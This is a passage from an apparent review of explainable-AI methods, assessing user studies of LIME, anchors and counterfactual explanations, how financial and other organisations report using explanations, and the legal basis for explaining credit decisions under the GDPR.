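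The workers were good at identifying the better classifier in all four cases. They did better with LIME than with word removal, and much better when SP-LIME's procedure had picked the documents. But no group saw the documents without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have chosen correctly anyway. Ribeiro and colleagues point to an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroup data and still missed the problem. This makes it more likely that the explanations helped, although a control group would have given better evidence.

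In a second experiment, crowd workers tried to repair the original classifier. Ten workers each read explanations of ten documents and marked the words that the classifier should ignore. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without those words, once for each worker, and showed each result to five new workers. The third round produced 250 classifiers. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so three people could produce an improved classifier in just under 11 minutes. Accuracy on the web pages rose, even though the workers didn't know about them, and it rose more when SP-LIME had picked the documents. The workers also largely agreed on which words to remove. Of the 200 words they removed on average with SP-LIME, at least half of the workers had selected 174.

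This is good evidence about decision quality, because the researchers measured the result on data that neither the workers nor the classifier had seen. But the task was favourable, because anyone who reads English can tell that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. In the lender's model, every feature looks sensible, and nobody could tell from a list of weights that missed payments shouldn't count against Ana.

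### Huskies and wolves

In the best-known of the 2016 experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Afterwards they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again. Three independent judges read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned the snow or the background.

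| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiment had no control group. The students answered the same questions about the same photographs before and after seeing the explanations, and some may have noticed the snow just because they looked a second time. This probably doesn't account for all 13 additional students, but finding out how many it does account for would require a group that looked twice without explanations.

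The experiment also included only a bad classifier. Trust would have fallen in the same way if LIME's explanations made people suspicious of every classifier. Testing whether explanations help people trust the right models requires at least one good model as well. If the explanations help, students should lose less trust in the good model than in the bad one.

### Predicting what a model will do

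In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested understanding by measuring whether explanations help people predict a model's output for new inputs. They designed the test to avoid several faults they saw in earlier ones.

Some earlier researchers had asked people to predict the output for the very cases they had just explained. This is trivial with LIME because it displays the predicted probability. Hase and Bansal also changed two features of the test that LIME's developers had used for anchors in 2018. First, they required a prediction for every case, because letting people skip cases favours explanations that apply to few of them. Ana's anchor, for example, applies to one customer in eight, so people who answered only for those customers would always be right while knowing nothing about the rest. Second, they balanced the cases by whether the model was correct. An accurate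 model usually gives the true answer, so without this balance people can predict its output well by guessing the truth and ignoring the explanation.

Hase and Bansal asked 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics to predict the outputs of two models. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other predicted from census records whether a person earned over $50,000. Participants had to answer every time, and the cases included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions. Each participant made predictions first without explanations and then again with them, for a total of 2,166 predictions across the group. The experiment tested five kinds of explanation: LIME, anchors, a series of small edits that leads to a different prediction, a "prototype" model that compares each case with a typical example, and a combination of all four.

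| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Census records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | **+11.3** | +1.0 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | +1.7 |
| Series of edits | +5.3 | −1.9 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 |
| All four combined | +0.3 | +3.8 |

Average accuracy without explanations was 71% for the census records and 63% for the reviews. Only LIME's gain on the census records was statistically significant (p = 0.014), with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 20 points. Even this result needs repeating, because ten independent comparisons of useless explanations would have a 13% chance of producing at least one that looked this good by luck. The experiment could also easily have missed a real gain of 5 points, since most of the intervals extended 9 or 10 points in either direction.

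No group went through the examples a second time without explanations, so practice may have contributed to the gains. It can't have contributed much, because people who received the other explanations had the same practice and mostly improved very little.

One of the altered reviews shows how a correct explanation can fail to help. The original called a film "bittersweet", and the model classified the review as positive. The altered version replaced that word with "teary" and changed two others, and the model classified it as negative. The anchor for the original was the single word "bittersweet", so it gave no information about reviews without that word. LIME listed all three changed words, but their weights were too small for anyone to expect the prediction to flip. After people had seen explanations, only 7 of 13 answers were correct, and no method raised accuracy on this review.

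### From single cases to the whole model

The same experiment provides some evidence about scope, because Hase and Bansal used two kinds of test. In the first, participants studied 16 cases with explanations, then predicted the model's output for other cases without looking back at those 16. To do well, they had to work out how the model behaves in general from local explanations. In the second, they saw one case and its explanation, then predicted the output for an altered version of that case.

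| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Other cases | Altered version of the explained case |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Series of edits | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| All four combined | −2.1 | +7.4 |
| *Simple average* | *+0.2* | *+6.1* |

Only the prototype's gain in the second test was statistically significant (p = 0.032). But the figures together suggest that local explanations helped people near the explained case and hardly at all elsewhere, as one would expect if the explanations are valid only near that case. Memory may also have contributed, because people had the explanation in front of them in the second test, whereas in the first some reported struggling to remember what they had learned.

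The choice of cases also matters. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, people judged and repaired a classifier better when a program had selected local explanations that covered the classifier's important features. Hase and Bansal didn't use such a procedure because it wouldn't have worked for all their methods, but they acknowledge that LIME and anchors might have done better with one. A developer who has only local explanations and wants colleagues to understand the whole model should therefore choose carefully which ones to show.

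### Counterfactuals with one value or a range

An interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature instead of the single value in an ordinary counterfactual, and any combination of values within the ranges leads to the wanted prediction. For Ana, the ranges might be an income of $50,000 to $60,000 and a history of 12 to 20 months.

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 crowd workers to estimate house prices in the Netherlands with the help of a random forest that used ten features. They randomly assigned each worker to one of four groups, which received no explanation, SHAP values, single-point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The counterfactuals showed which changes to a house would lower the model's estimate by €50,000.

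The trial had three stages:

1. For 20 houses, people saw the features, the model's estimate and the explanation. They guessed the true price and then learned what it was.
2. For another 20 houses, they saw only the features. They guessed both the true price and the model's estimate, then saw both figures and the explanation.
3. For 30 more houses, they chose whether to rely on the model's estimate or their own. Larger errors reduced their chance of winning a £50 gift card. In half of these cases, the researchers hid three of the ten features.

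The table compares each group with the group that received no explanation. The first row is in standard deviations, after the researchers rescaled the errors.

| | SHAP | Single point | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: error in the guessed price | −0.10 (p = 0.16) | −0.12 (p = 0.08) | **−0.16 (p < 0.05)** |
| Stage 2: error in guessing the price or the model's estimate | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
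| Stage 3: choosing the model, all features visible | No significant difference | No significant difference | **More often (p < 0.01)** |
| Stage 3: choosing the model, three features hidden | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Röber and colleagues conclude that interval counterfactuals are superior and improve people's understanding of the model, while single-point counterfactuals do not significantly improve it. The results do not fully support either claim. In the first stage, the three kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly from one another, and the estimated benefit of a single point was three-quarters of that of an interval. Only the interval's benefit was statistically significant, but both estimates were close to the usual threshold, so this is weak evidence that intervals are better.

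The first stage was also a poor test of understanding, because people could see the model's estimate and guess the price fairly well by copying it, without knowing how the model works. The result is better described as a small improvement in decision quality. The second stage tested understanding directly by asking people to predict the model's estimate for a new house. None of the explanations helped, even though everyone had already worked through 20 explained houses. As in Hase and Bansal's first test, local explanations didn't give people knowledge of the whole model.

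The third stage measured trust by what people did, which is more informative than asking them. People generally made larger errors when they relied on their own judgment than when they followed the model, so those who saw intervals were probably right to rely on it more. But everyone worked with the same moderately accurate model, so the trial can't show whether interval counterfactuals would also increase reliance on a model as poor as the husky classifier. If they did, they would do harm.

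### One explanation for a group of people

The idea of testing group counterfactuals on people came from dairy farmers. They were trying out a model that predicts which cows will develop mastitis, an inflammation of the udder, and it often flagged several similar cows at once. In focus groups, the farmers said they would learn more about illness in the herd from a shared explanation than from a different one for each cow.

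Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, tested this on 207 people recruited online. Few of them would have known much about cows, so the researchers used a model that predicts from census records whether someone earns over $50,000. Every explanation named two changes that would have reversed the prediction, for example in weekly hours and education. The participants fell into three groups:

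- 68 people saw individual counterfactuals, whose target values differed from person to person. One man would have needed to work 45 hours a week and another 50.
- 70 people saw group counterfactuals, which gave the same targets for five similar people, such as 50 hours a week and a Bachelor's degree.
- 69 people saw the group counterfactuals with a note that the person belonged to a group with similar characteristics.

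In the training phase, participants guessed the model's prediction for 40 people and saw the correct answer and an explanation after each guess. They then made predictions for 40 new people without feedback. The satisfaction and trust scores are sums of eight ratings.

| | Individual | Group | Group with note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions after training | 81.6% | 83.9% | 83.2% |
| Gain since the training phase (points) | 1.9 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
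| Satisfaction | 26.6 | 25.8 | 28.5 |
| Trust | 24.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 |

The three groups didn't differ significantly on any of the measures after training. People shown group counterfactuals scored 2.3 points higher than those shown individual ones, which is about one more correct answer out of 40. Judging by the spread of the scores, the true effect of group counterfactuals could be anywhere from 1 point worse to more than 5 points better.

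Warren and colleagues nevertheless describe the improvements as "modest but definite". They rely on a separate trend test, which showed scores rising from the first group to the second to the third. Average accuracy doesn't follow this order, because people who saw the note did slightly worse than those who saw the group counterfactuals alone. "Possible" would be a better word than "definite". The researchers also point out that people were already right about 80% of the time during training, which left little room for improvement.

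Every group received explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of them helped. Accuracy rose from 79.5% to 82.9% overall, but people had practised on 40 cases and seen the right answer each time, which may explain the whole increase.

One exploratory result may be useful for designing group explanations. The cases appeared in random order, and people tended to be more accurate on groups whose five members happened to appear close together. The link was strongest among those who saw the note, with a correlation of −0.69 between accuracy and the gaps between a group's members. With only eight groups, even this correlation falls just short of statistical significance, but showing the members of a cohort one after another requires no extra work.

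The experiment tested a rather weak form of cohort explanation. Participants saw five separate explanations with the same target values, but nobody told them who belonged to the group or where its boundary lay. A rule such as "customers with under two years of history need an income of at least $50,000" gives both the group and the boundary. Rawal and Lakkaraju tested their subgroup rules on only 21 people. Warren and colleagues report that the rules appeared to help developers detect bias in a model, but that it is unclear whether the differences were statistically significant. The computer tests give good reasons to prefer well-chosen cohorts, but these two experiments don't establish that cohort explanations help people understand a model better.

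### Which counterfactuals people prefer

Most programs that generate counterfactuals look for the one closest to the original case, on the assumption that a smaller change is easier to make. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) asked people whether they agreed with this assumption.

In a pilot study, 20 crowd workers imagined that a lender had refused them, and chose between two ways of getting approved in each of 20 scenarios. One option was the nearer counterfactual by the standard distance measure, and the other was nearer when the researchers weighted features by how hard they thought each would be to change. The workers chose the standard option in 63.81% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so distance captures something people care about but misses a good deal.

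The researchers' own weights did even worse because, judging by the workers' comments, people differed in what they found easy to change. One worker would rather have moved from the private sector to a government job than ask for a smaller loan. Two others both thought the loan amount was the easiest to change, but one ranked education as the hardest and the other ranked the credit score as the hardest.

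A follow-up study therefore gave each person individual weights. The researchers interviewed 41 people twice, for about an hour each time. In the first interview, participants compared 25 pairs of options, and a program turned their answers into a weight for each feature. It used Rawal and Lakkaraju's method, which had previously been used only with simulated users. In the second interview, participants chose between the nearest option by the standard measure and the nearest by their own weights. They preferred the option based on their own weights 80.2% of the time.

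The interviewers also looked for limits by gradually making one option more demanding until the person switched to the other or refused both. One participant wouldn't accept a target credit score above 780, because getting past that would take years of on-time payments. Another ruled out raising their income by more than 20%, because it would require a new job. Rounding the numbers made no difference, as people chose a rounded figure over an exact one 50.64% of the time.

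These results matter for the choice between Ana's two counterfactuals. Whether six months or $8,000 is the smaller change depended on the reference data, and neither dataset included any information about Ana. If she can raise her income by at most 20%, her limit is $50,400, and the $8,000 raise falls just within it. A lender could ask applicants for such limits, as Choudhury and colleagues suggest, and leave out options that exceed them. However, their participants only imagined being refused, and the study measured their preferences. It didn't test whether they understood the model or could have made the changes.

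### What ratings measure

Other researchers have asked people to rate counterfactuals instead of choosing between them. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed ratings by 206 people, ten of whom they excluded for careless answers. Each participant rated 30 counterfactuals for overall satisfaction and for seven specific qualities. In one scenario, a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education who worked 20 hours a week would need a Bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary.

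The two qualities that best predicted satisfaction were feasibility, meaning the person could realistically make the change, and trust, meaning they believed the change would bring about the promised result. On a six-point scale, an extra point for either was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction when the other ratings stayed the same, compared with 0.17 for completeness. All seven qualities together accounted for 76% of the variation in satisfaction.

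Making a counterfactual more feasible wouldn't necessarily raise satisfaction by that amount. The same person gave all eight ratings of a scenario, and someone who dislikes an explanation in general may rate it lower on everything. Domnich and colleagues think that people form an overall impression of quality and don't separate most of its components.

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared people's ratings with the measures computer scientists use. Their 167 participants rated 85 counterfactuals for models that classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, predict obesity levels, and detect heart disease. About 24 people rated each counterfactual on five qualities, and the researchers combined these ratings into one score. They then computed seven standard measures, including the distance from the original case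 and the number of features changed.

Only one of the seven measures, the "trust score", correlated significantly with the combined score across all 85 counterfactuals. Despite its name, it involves no human judgement. It measures whether the altered case is closer to real cases with its new prediction than to cases of any other class. Its correlation was 0.31, so it accounted for only about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in size. Liedeker and colleagues also tried every combination of the measures in five kinds of statistical model, and most of these models predicted the ratings of new counterfactuals worse than guessing the average.

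The three datasets gave conflicting results. Several measures correlated negatively with the ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity, while none correlated significantly for heart disease. Liedeker and colleagues infer that people preferred few and small changes to a mushroom but more comprehensive changes in the obesity cases. However, their scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and they don't mention reversing it. If they didn't, the signs mean the opposite, and people preferred larger changes to the mushrooms. The main finding doesn't depend on this, because reversing the scale wouldn't change how weak the correlations are. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large effects within each one.

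Distance understandably matters less here than in Choudhury and colleagues' experiments. A smaller change may take a loan applicant less effort, but nobody has to change a mushroom's smell, so a person rating such an explanation has no obvious reason to prefer a small change.

### Why the results differ

People are poor judges of how much an explanation has taught them. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the model had made its prediction. In the census test, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between 2.6 points worse and 5.3 points better, so the ratings didn't clearly indicate who would predict the model correctly. A combination of all four explanations received one of the highest average ratings, 5.1, but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. LIME got the highest rating in that test and also helped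 the most, so ratings aren't always misleading, but a company that relied on them alone couldn't tell which highly rated explanations helped.

Domnich and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with opposite results. In van der Waa and colleagues' experiment, counterfactuals increased satisfaction and trust but didn't significantly improve people's predictions. In Wang and Yin's, counterfactuals improved people's predictions but didn't reliably increase their confidence or trust in the model. Both results can be true because people may be reassured by an explanation they can't use, or may learn something about a model that makes them trust it less, as the students did when they discovered that the classifier relied on snow.

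An explanation can also improve people's decisions without improving their understanding of the model. In the house-price trial, people with interval counterfactuals made slightly better estimates while the model's figure was visible, but were no better at predicting the model's output. Conversely, a loan officer might learn exactly how the lender's model scores newcomers and still make worse decisions than the model if she overrules it too often. How much an explanation improves decisions therefore also depends on the quality of the model and on what the person already knows.

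The results differ partly because the tasks did. Choudhury and colleagues cite two experiments with over 330 participants in which people made better predictions with counterfactuals than with causal explanations or no explanation. Participants found changes in categories easier to interpret than changes in a mixture of categories and numbers. The house-price trial used ten features, most of them numerical, and Röber and colleagues acknowledge that it was more complex than most. Single-point counterfactuals may well help with simple models but not with complicated ones.

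The results also depend on who takes part. Domnich and colleagues found that people with experience in machine learning or a medical background tended to rate explanations differently from others. In the house-price trial, men made larger errors than women and relied on the model less, a difference the researchers hadn't planned to study and couldn't explain. Most participants in all these experiments were crowd workers or students who had nothing to lose if an explanation misled them.

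Ana does have something to lose, and her case shows why a lender shouldn't choose explanations by how much they satisfy customers. Based on Domnich and colleagues' results, she would probably rate LIME's misleading advice higher than either of the changes that would really get her approved if it seemed more feasible and she believed it would work, at least until she applied again. To catch the error beforehand, the lender could ask a few customers to predict the model's decision for several altered applications and compare their answers with what the model does.

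## How organisations report using each level

Interviews and surveys suggest that organisations' own staff, not customers like Ana, have so far been the main users of explanations.

### Who received explanations in 2019

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with roughly 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams didn't yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so answered questions such as "Does your organization use ML model explanations?" and said who the explanations were for.

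Neither group was a random sample. Fiddler Labs, a start-up that sells explanation software, led the first set of interviews and so had an interest in finding demand for it. Most organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, and probably cared more about explanations than other organisations do. The paper lists eight of the systems that the second group had deployed.

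| Purpose of the model | Explanation | Who read it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting loan repayment | Feature attribution | Loan officers |
| Assessing insurance risk | Feature attribution | Risk analysts |
| Spotting malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Content moderators |
| Distributing cash | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Detecting smiles | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Judging the sentiment of posts | Feature attribution | Engineers |
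| Access to Medicare | Counterfactuals | Engineers |
| Detecting objects in images | Smallest change that fools the model | Engineers |

Engineers read the explanations in five of the eight cases, and other staff read them in the other three. None of the explanations went to the person the prediction was about. All eight were local. No interviewee had deployed a global method, although some had studied such methods in research.

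The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations internal. Experts often disagreed with the explanations, sometimes because the model had learned a coincidental pattern. Some organisations therefore had a person check each explanation before anyone else saw it. Some methods were too slow to run while a customer waited. Realistic counterfactuals were hard to find, and an explanation might reveal private information about people in the training data. One research scientist said that senior managers had strongly promoted explainability, and Bhatt and colleagues add that it sometimes became a formality.

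### What British finance firms reported in 2024 and 2026

Larger surveys give more recent figures, but with less detail. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Three-quarters already used AI, and 81% of those used some explanation method. The most popular methods were feature importance (72%) and SHAP (64%), and over half of the firms used three or more.

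The apparent growth in global explanations since 2019 may partly reflect differences in terminology. The Bank describes feature importance as a general ranking of features, which is a global explanation, but Bhatt and colleagues use the same term for scores that explain one prediction. SHAP values could belong to either level, and the Bank's report doesn't divide the methods by scope.

The figures are also percentages of firms, and the median firm had nine uses of AI, so a firm that had computed SHAP values once for one model would count the same as one that reviewed them for every refusal. The percentages don't show who read the explanations or whether anyone changed a model or a decision as a result. To find that out, the regulators would have to ask how many models each firm had altered or withdrawn because of an explanation.

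Firms could evidently have the tools without fully understanding their systems. The regulators also asked firms how well they understood the AI they used, whether they had built it or bought it. Only 34% claimed a complete understanding and 46% a partial one, although this question included firms that were still planning to use AI. The Bank attributes the incomplete understanding mainly to models from outside suppliers.

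Firms have since become more dependent on such models. The two regulators' next survey, published in October 2026, had answers from 196 firms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), an article in a legal directory, reports that third-party systems made up 39% of all AI systems and 53% of those the firms considered highly material. It adds that most of the detailed findings come from 105 firms, and that comparisons with 2024 are uncertain because the respondents and questions changed.

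The law firm Lewis Silkin reports in *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, but only 24% did for systems they had bought. Legal 500 reports that 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for highly material third-party systems.

Model-agnostic methods could help in principle, but LIME's default settings require 5,000 queries per explanation, which the supplier would have to allow at an affordable price. Generative AI also made up 56% of the reported systems. A chatbot that drafts letters has no short list of features like the lender's, so there is no obvious equivalent to ranking income, history and missed payments.

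### Checking a model before launch

Before a lender launches a model, it needs to know whether the model behaves sensibly overall, which is a global question. Data scientists in finance told Bhatt and colleagues that their internal risk and legal teams had to review every model. The data scientists hoped to use explanations to check whether a model's reasoning was sound and whether small changes in the inputs caused unexpectedly large changes in the output.

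Such a test would reveal the jump at the lender's two-year threshold only if the analyst included a customer close to it.

One company in the interviews, which the paper calls Organisation A, helps financial institutions explain their credit models. Before a launch, risk analysts reviewed local SHAP explanations to answer a global question, namely whether the model used the same features as a person would.

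Organisation A planned to add what it called a global version that would average the SHAP values of everyone with the same prediction, such as all refused applicants. This is a cohort explanation, and the loan model shows what it could hide. Suppose the lender has refused two people, Ana and an established customer with an average income of $50,000 and 2 missed payments.

| SHAP value (points) | Ana | Established customer | Average |
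|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −6 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Length of history | −6 | +0.25 | −2.9 |
| Missed payments | −1.5 | −15.75 | −8.6 |

Judging by the average, missed payments seem to be the main reason for refusals. That is true of the established customer, but Ana's missed payment had no effect on her score. A group defined by the model's decision can include people refused for entirely different reasons.

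Using human expectations as the standard is also risky. Most loan officers would expect a missed payment to count against any applicant, so they might accept SHAP's −1.5 for Ana and reject a correct explanation that gave the missed payment zero. Organisation A preferred SHAP to LIME because LIME's explanations often clashed with intuition, but intuition is a poor way to choose between conflicting explanations. A surprising explanation is a good reason to query the model directly, since the model itself may be behaving unexpectedly.

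### Finding weak spots and watching for change

The data scientists in the first set of interviews wanted to find regions of the input space where their models performed worse than average. Cohort-level explanations suit this task, but the company that came closest to trying them had trouble combining its local explanations.

Organisation B analysed video of drivers' faces. Its engineers used heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that matter to a prediction, to see why a model had detected a smile where there was none. This worked on very small datasets, but they couldn't do it for 100 million frames. Averaging the heatmaps didn't help, because a pixel that shows a mouth in one frame may show a cheek or the car seat in another. The company considered clustering the heatmaps instead, but people would still have had to inspect and label each cluster.

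This limits the advice in Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega's *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021). They suggest that practitioners can build a global understanding by explaining single cases first, then groups, then parts of the model, and finally the whole model. Pooling explanations is easier for tables because a column such as income means the same thing in every row. Even in tables, an average can be wrong for some members of the group, as the two refusals show.

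Organisation B's heatmaps showed that a model trained to detect raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. The company dealt with such shortcuts partly by training separate models for signs of drowsiness, such as yawning or closed eyes, and combining their results with a simple model. This is better evidence of use than a survey answer, because the company describes a change to its design as well as a tool.

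Customers may change after launch even if the model does not. One organisation could already measure how far each feature had drifted from the training data but wanted to "cross-reference [this] with which features are impacting the model a lot." That comparison can be misleading if it uses global figures for each feature's impact.

Suppose the average income of the lender's customers rises by $2,000. The global effect of income is 0.5 points per $1,000, so the lender would expect the average score to rise by 1 point. But if only new customers' incomes have risen, by $4,000 each, the average score rises by 2 points. If only established customers' incomes have risen, no score changes. The lender can get the right answer in both cases by measuring drift separately in the two cohorts.

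A cohort explanation can still miss errors, because it doesn't show whether the model's predictions come true. Even if the lender knows exactly how its model scores new customers, it has to compare predictions with outcomes in each cohort to find where the model is inaccurate, but it seldom learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Fairness checks need the same combination, because a difference in refusal rates between two groups doesn't show its cause, and an explanation of each group doesn't show how many people the difference affects. In the 2024 survey, 34% of firms reported AI-specific data practices for ethics, bias and fairness, and another 40% relied on general ones. The Bank of England doesn't say how many of these firms compared explanations between groups.

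Lewis Silkin report that, in the 2026 survey, human approval and reviews before launch were widespread, but continued monitoring and periodic reviews were much less common. A cohort that worked well at launch could therefore become inaccurate without anyone noticing.

### Reviewing one person's case

A local explanation suits a loan officer reviewing a particular refusal. Organisation A gave decision-makers SHAP values as percentages, with a sign for the direction of each effect. A decision-maker might read, for example, that age accounted for 55% of a decision. In this format, Ana's refusal would be 44% due to income, 44% to length of history and 11% to missed payments.

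Percentages leave out the size of the SHAP values. Ana's values add up to −13.5 points, but someone with values ten times as large would get the same percentages. An officer who saw only the percentages couldn't tell whether an applicant was narrowly refused or far from approval.

The organisations that explained loan, insurance and review-moderation models evaluated the explanations for completeness, which means checking that the numbers add up as they should. Ana's explanation passes this test even though it assigns 11% to a payment that made no difference. The test can catch calculation errors, but it can't show whether the background customers were the right comparison.

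According to Bhatt and colleagues, Organisation A generated its explanations after decision-makers had checked the model's outputs and decided whether to overrule them. An explanation produced at that point can help document a decision or answer a complaint, but it can't have influenced the decision. Anyone who wants explanations to improve reviews has to show them earlier and then test whether the officers' decisions get better.

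Customer-support staff could use the same SHAP values to tell people what had gone into a decision. Organisation A did not yet show explanations to customers directly, but hoped to eventually.

Firms that give customers explanations can overestimate how well those explanations work. In October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice from its contact with firms. The FCA's concerns, as summarised in Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), include technical explanations that consumers can't understand and firms that describe how a model works without showing that it produces good outcomes. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, some firms had assumed that their AI outputs were clear without testing them on different groups of consumers.

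The same article describes a firm that used AI to reword its replies to complaints. Before using the new wording, the firm showed it to a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. Asking consumers is better than assuming the wording is clear, but their impressions don't show how much they understood.

### Advising the person affected

Counterfactuals seem the obvious choice for advising people on what to change, and organisations told Bhatt and colleagues that they liked them because users find them easy to understand. The one documented case is Organisation C, a healthcare company. It hoped to flag errors in people's applications for Medicare (the American public health insurance mainly for older people) and explain how to correct them.

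Counterfactuals are well suited to correcting forms because nothing else about the applicant changes. To avoid impossible suggestions, Organisation C used real data to guide the search and let experts limit what could change. The method could still miss the smallest possible change, since a search that uses only a model's outputs can't guarantee finding it. A change that reverses the prediction may also make the form incorrect. If the model rejects an application because of an unusual but correct date of birth, the right response is to fix the model.

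Engineers also used the counterfactuals to compare models. They calculated the average distance between the original cases and their counterfactuals, and took a larger distance as a sign of a more robust model. Organisation D similarly measured how much someone would have to alter an adult or violent image to get it past the organisation's filters.

It makes sense to want that distance to be large for an image filter, where the person trying to change the result is an attacker, but less clearly so for a lender. If one model would approve Ana with $8,000 more income and another only with $16,000 more, the second would score higher on robustness, although following its advice would take twice the increase in income. An average distance doesn't show whether a model is hard to manipulate or just requires more of honest applicants.

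### A proposal to give doctors cohorts instead of scores

An insurer in the same interviews, Organisation F, wanted to explain a driver's premium by showing how it had priced similar drivers. It used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction. Many of the most influential examples were unusual drivers who affected every prediction but weren't similar to any particular customer. The calculations were also too slow to give customers answers.

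Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, proposes building medical foundation models around similar cases from the start. Foundation models learn general patterns from a large body of records before developers adapt them to particular tasks. These medical models usually return a risk score, but Zheng wants them to return a group of comparable past patients and their outcomes.

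Zheng gives the example of a kidney specialist whose patient has a rising level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally remove. The specialist wants to know which earlier patients with similar illnesses, kidney function and test results developed acute kidney injury, and why. Zheng argues that feature attributions show which inputs the model weighed most heavily, which isn't what she asked.

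Suppose the model returns a comparison group of 200 patients, 30 of whom developed kidney injury. The specialist could remove those who were taking a drug that her patient isn't taking and count again, which she can't do with a score of 15%. For this to work, the group must be defined precisely enough to check whether any given patient belongs. It must also suit the question, because the best comparison group for kidney injury may not be the best one for heart failure in the same patient.

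The proposal has four stages:

1. Developers find and correct poor or biased records before training. A missing blood test, for example, may mean that a doctor thought it unnecessary.
2. They train the model to place clinically similar patients close together, and to separate them from patients who look similar but differ in an important way.
3. They preserve these similarities within each type of data, such as scans and laboratory results, so that one type doesn't distort the others.
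4. Clinicians review and correct the groups. Changes in the groups over time also serve as a warning of drift.

Developers could add these functions to an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Zheng calls the paper a perspective and presents its four case studies as illustrations, although they draw on operational settings. He also states five hypotheses that could prove the framework wrong. The framework is therefore a proposal that others still have to test, not a description of how hospitals normally work.

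Zheng's groups would contain patients with similar clinical features and known outcomes, whereas the cohorts that CohEx or REPID finds contain cases that a model treats alike. A doctor could check the outcomes and still not know why the model selected these patients as similar, so the selection itself would need explaining.

Matching patients more closely leaves fewer to learn from. If 20 past patients are comparable and 3 of them developed kidney injury, the rate is still 15%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. Past outcomes also depend on past treatment. If most of the 20 avoided injury because their doctors acted early, the low rate would be a reason to treat the new patient early too, but clinicians could easily misread it as a reason to wait.

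## What the law requires of explanations

None of the eight deployed systems that Bhatt and colleagues described in 2019 explained a decision to the person it affected. The law often entitles that person to an explanation of a credit decision. European and American rules require different things, so a letter that satisfies one may not satisfy the other.

### The 2017 argument for counterfactuals

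Before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, Wachter and colleagues argued that it contained no legally binding right to an explanation. They thought any such right would cover only fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Companies also had reasons to resist, since an explanation might reveal trade secrets or other people's data, or help applicants game the system.

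Wachter and colleagues got around these obstacles by starting from what the affected person wants, which may be to understand the decision, contest it or get a different one next time. A company can help with all three without explaining the model's internal logic. If the lender tells Ana that it would have approved her at an income of $50,000, she learns that her income mattered, she can object if her file contains the wrong figure, and she knows what income to aim for. Wachter and colleagues wanted companies to give such explanations for approvals as well as refusals, whether or not a human took part in the decision.

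One counterfactual may not serve all three aims equally well. Suppose Ana had been a customer for 25 months but the lender had recorded 18 by mistake. With the right figure she would have scored 65, enough to get the loan. A letter that mentioned only her income would give her no reason to check that figure, so she would miss the error.

Counterfactuals also reveal part of the model. Every refused newcomer would get the same target of $50,000, so two of them could work out the lender's rule by comparing letters. Each letter would reveal much less about a model with hundreds of features.

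### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The Court of Justice of the European Union has since held, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), that the GDPR does contain a right to an explanation. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer (CK in the judgment) a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as Article 15 of the GDPR requires.

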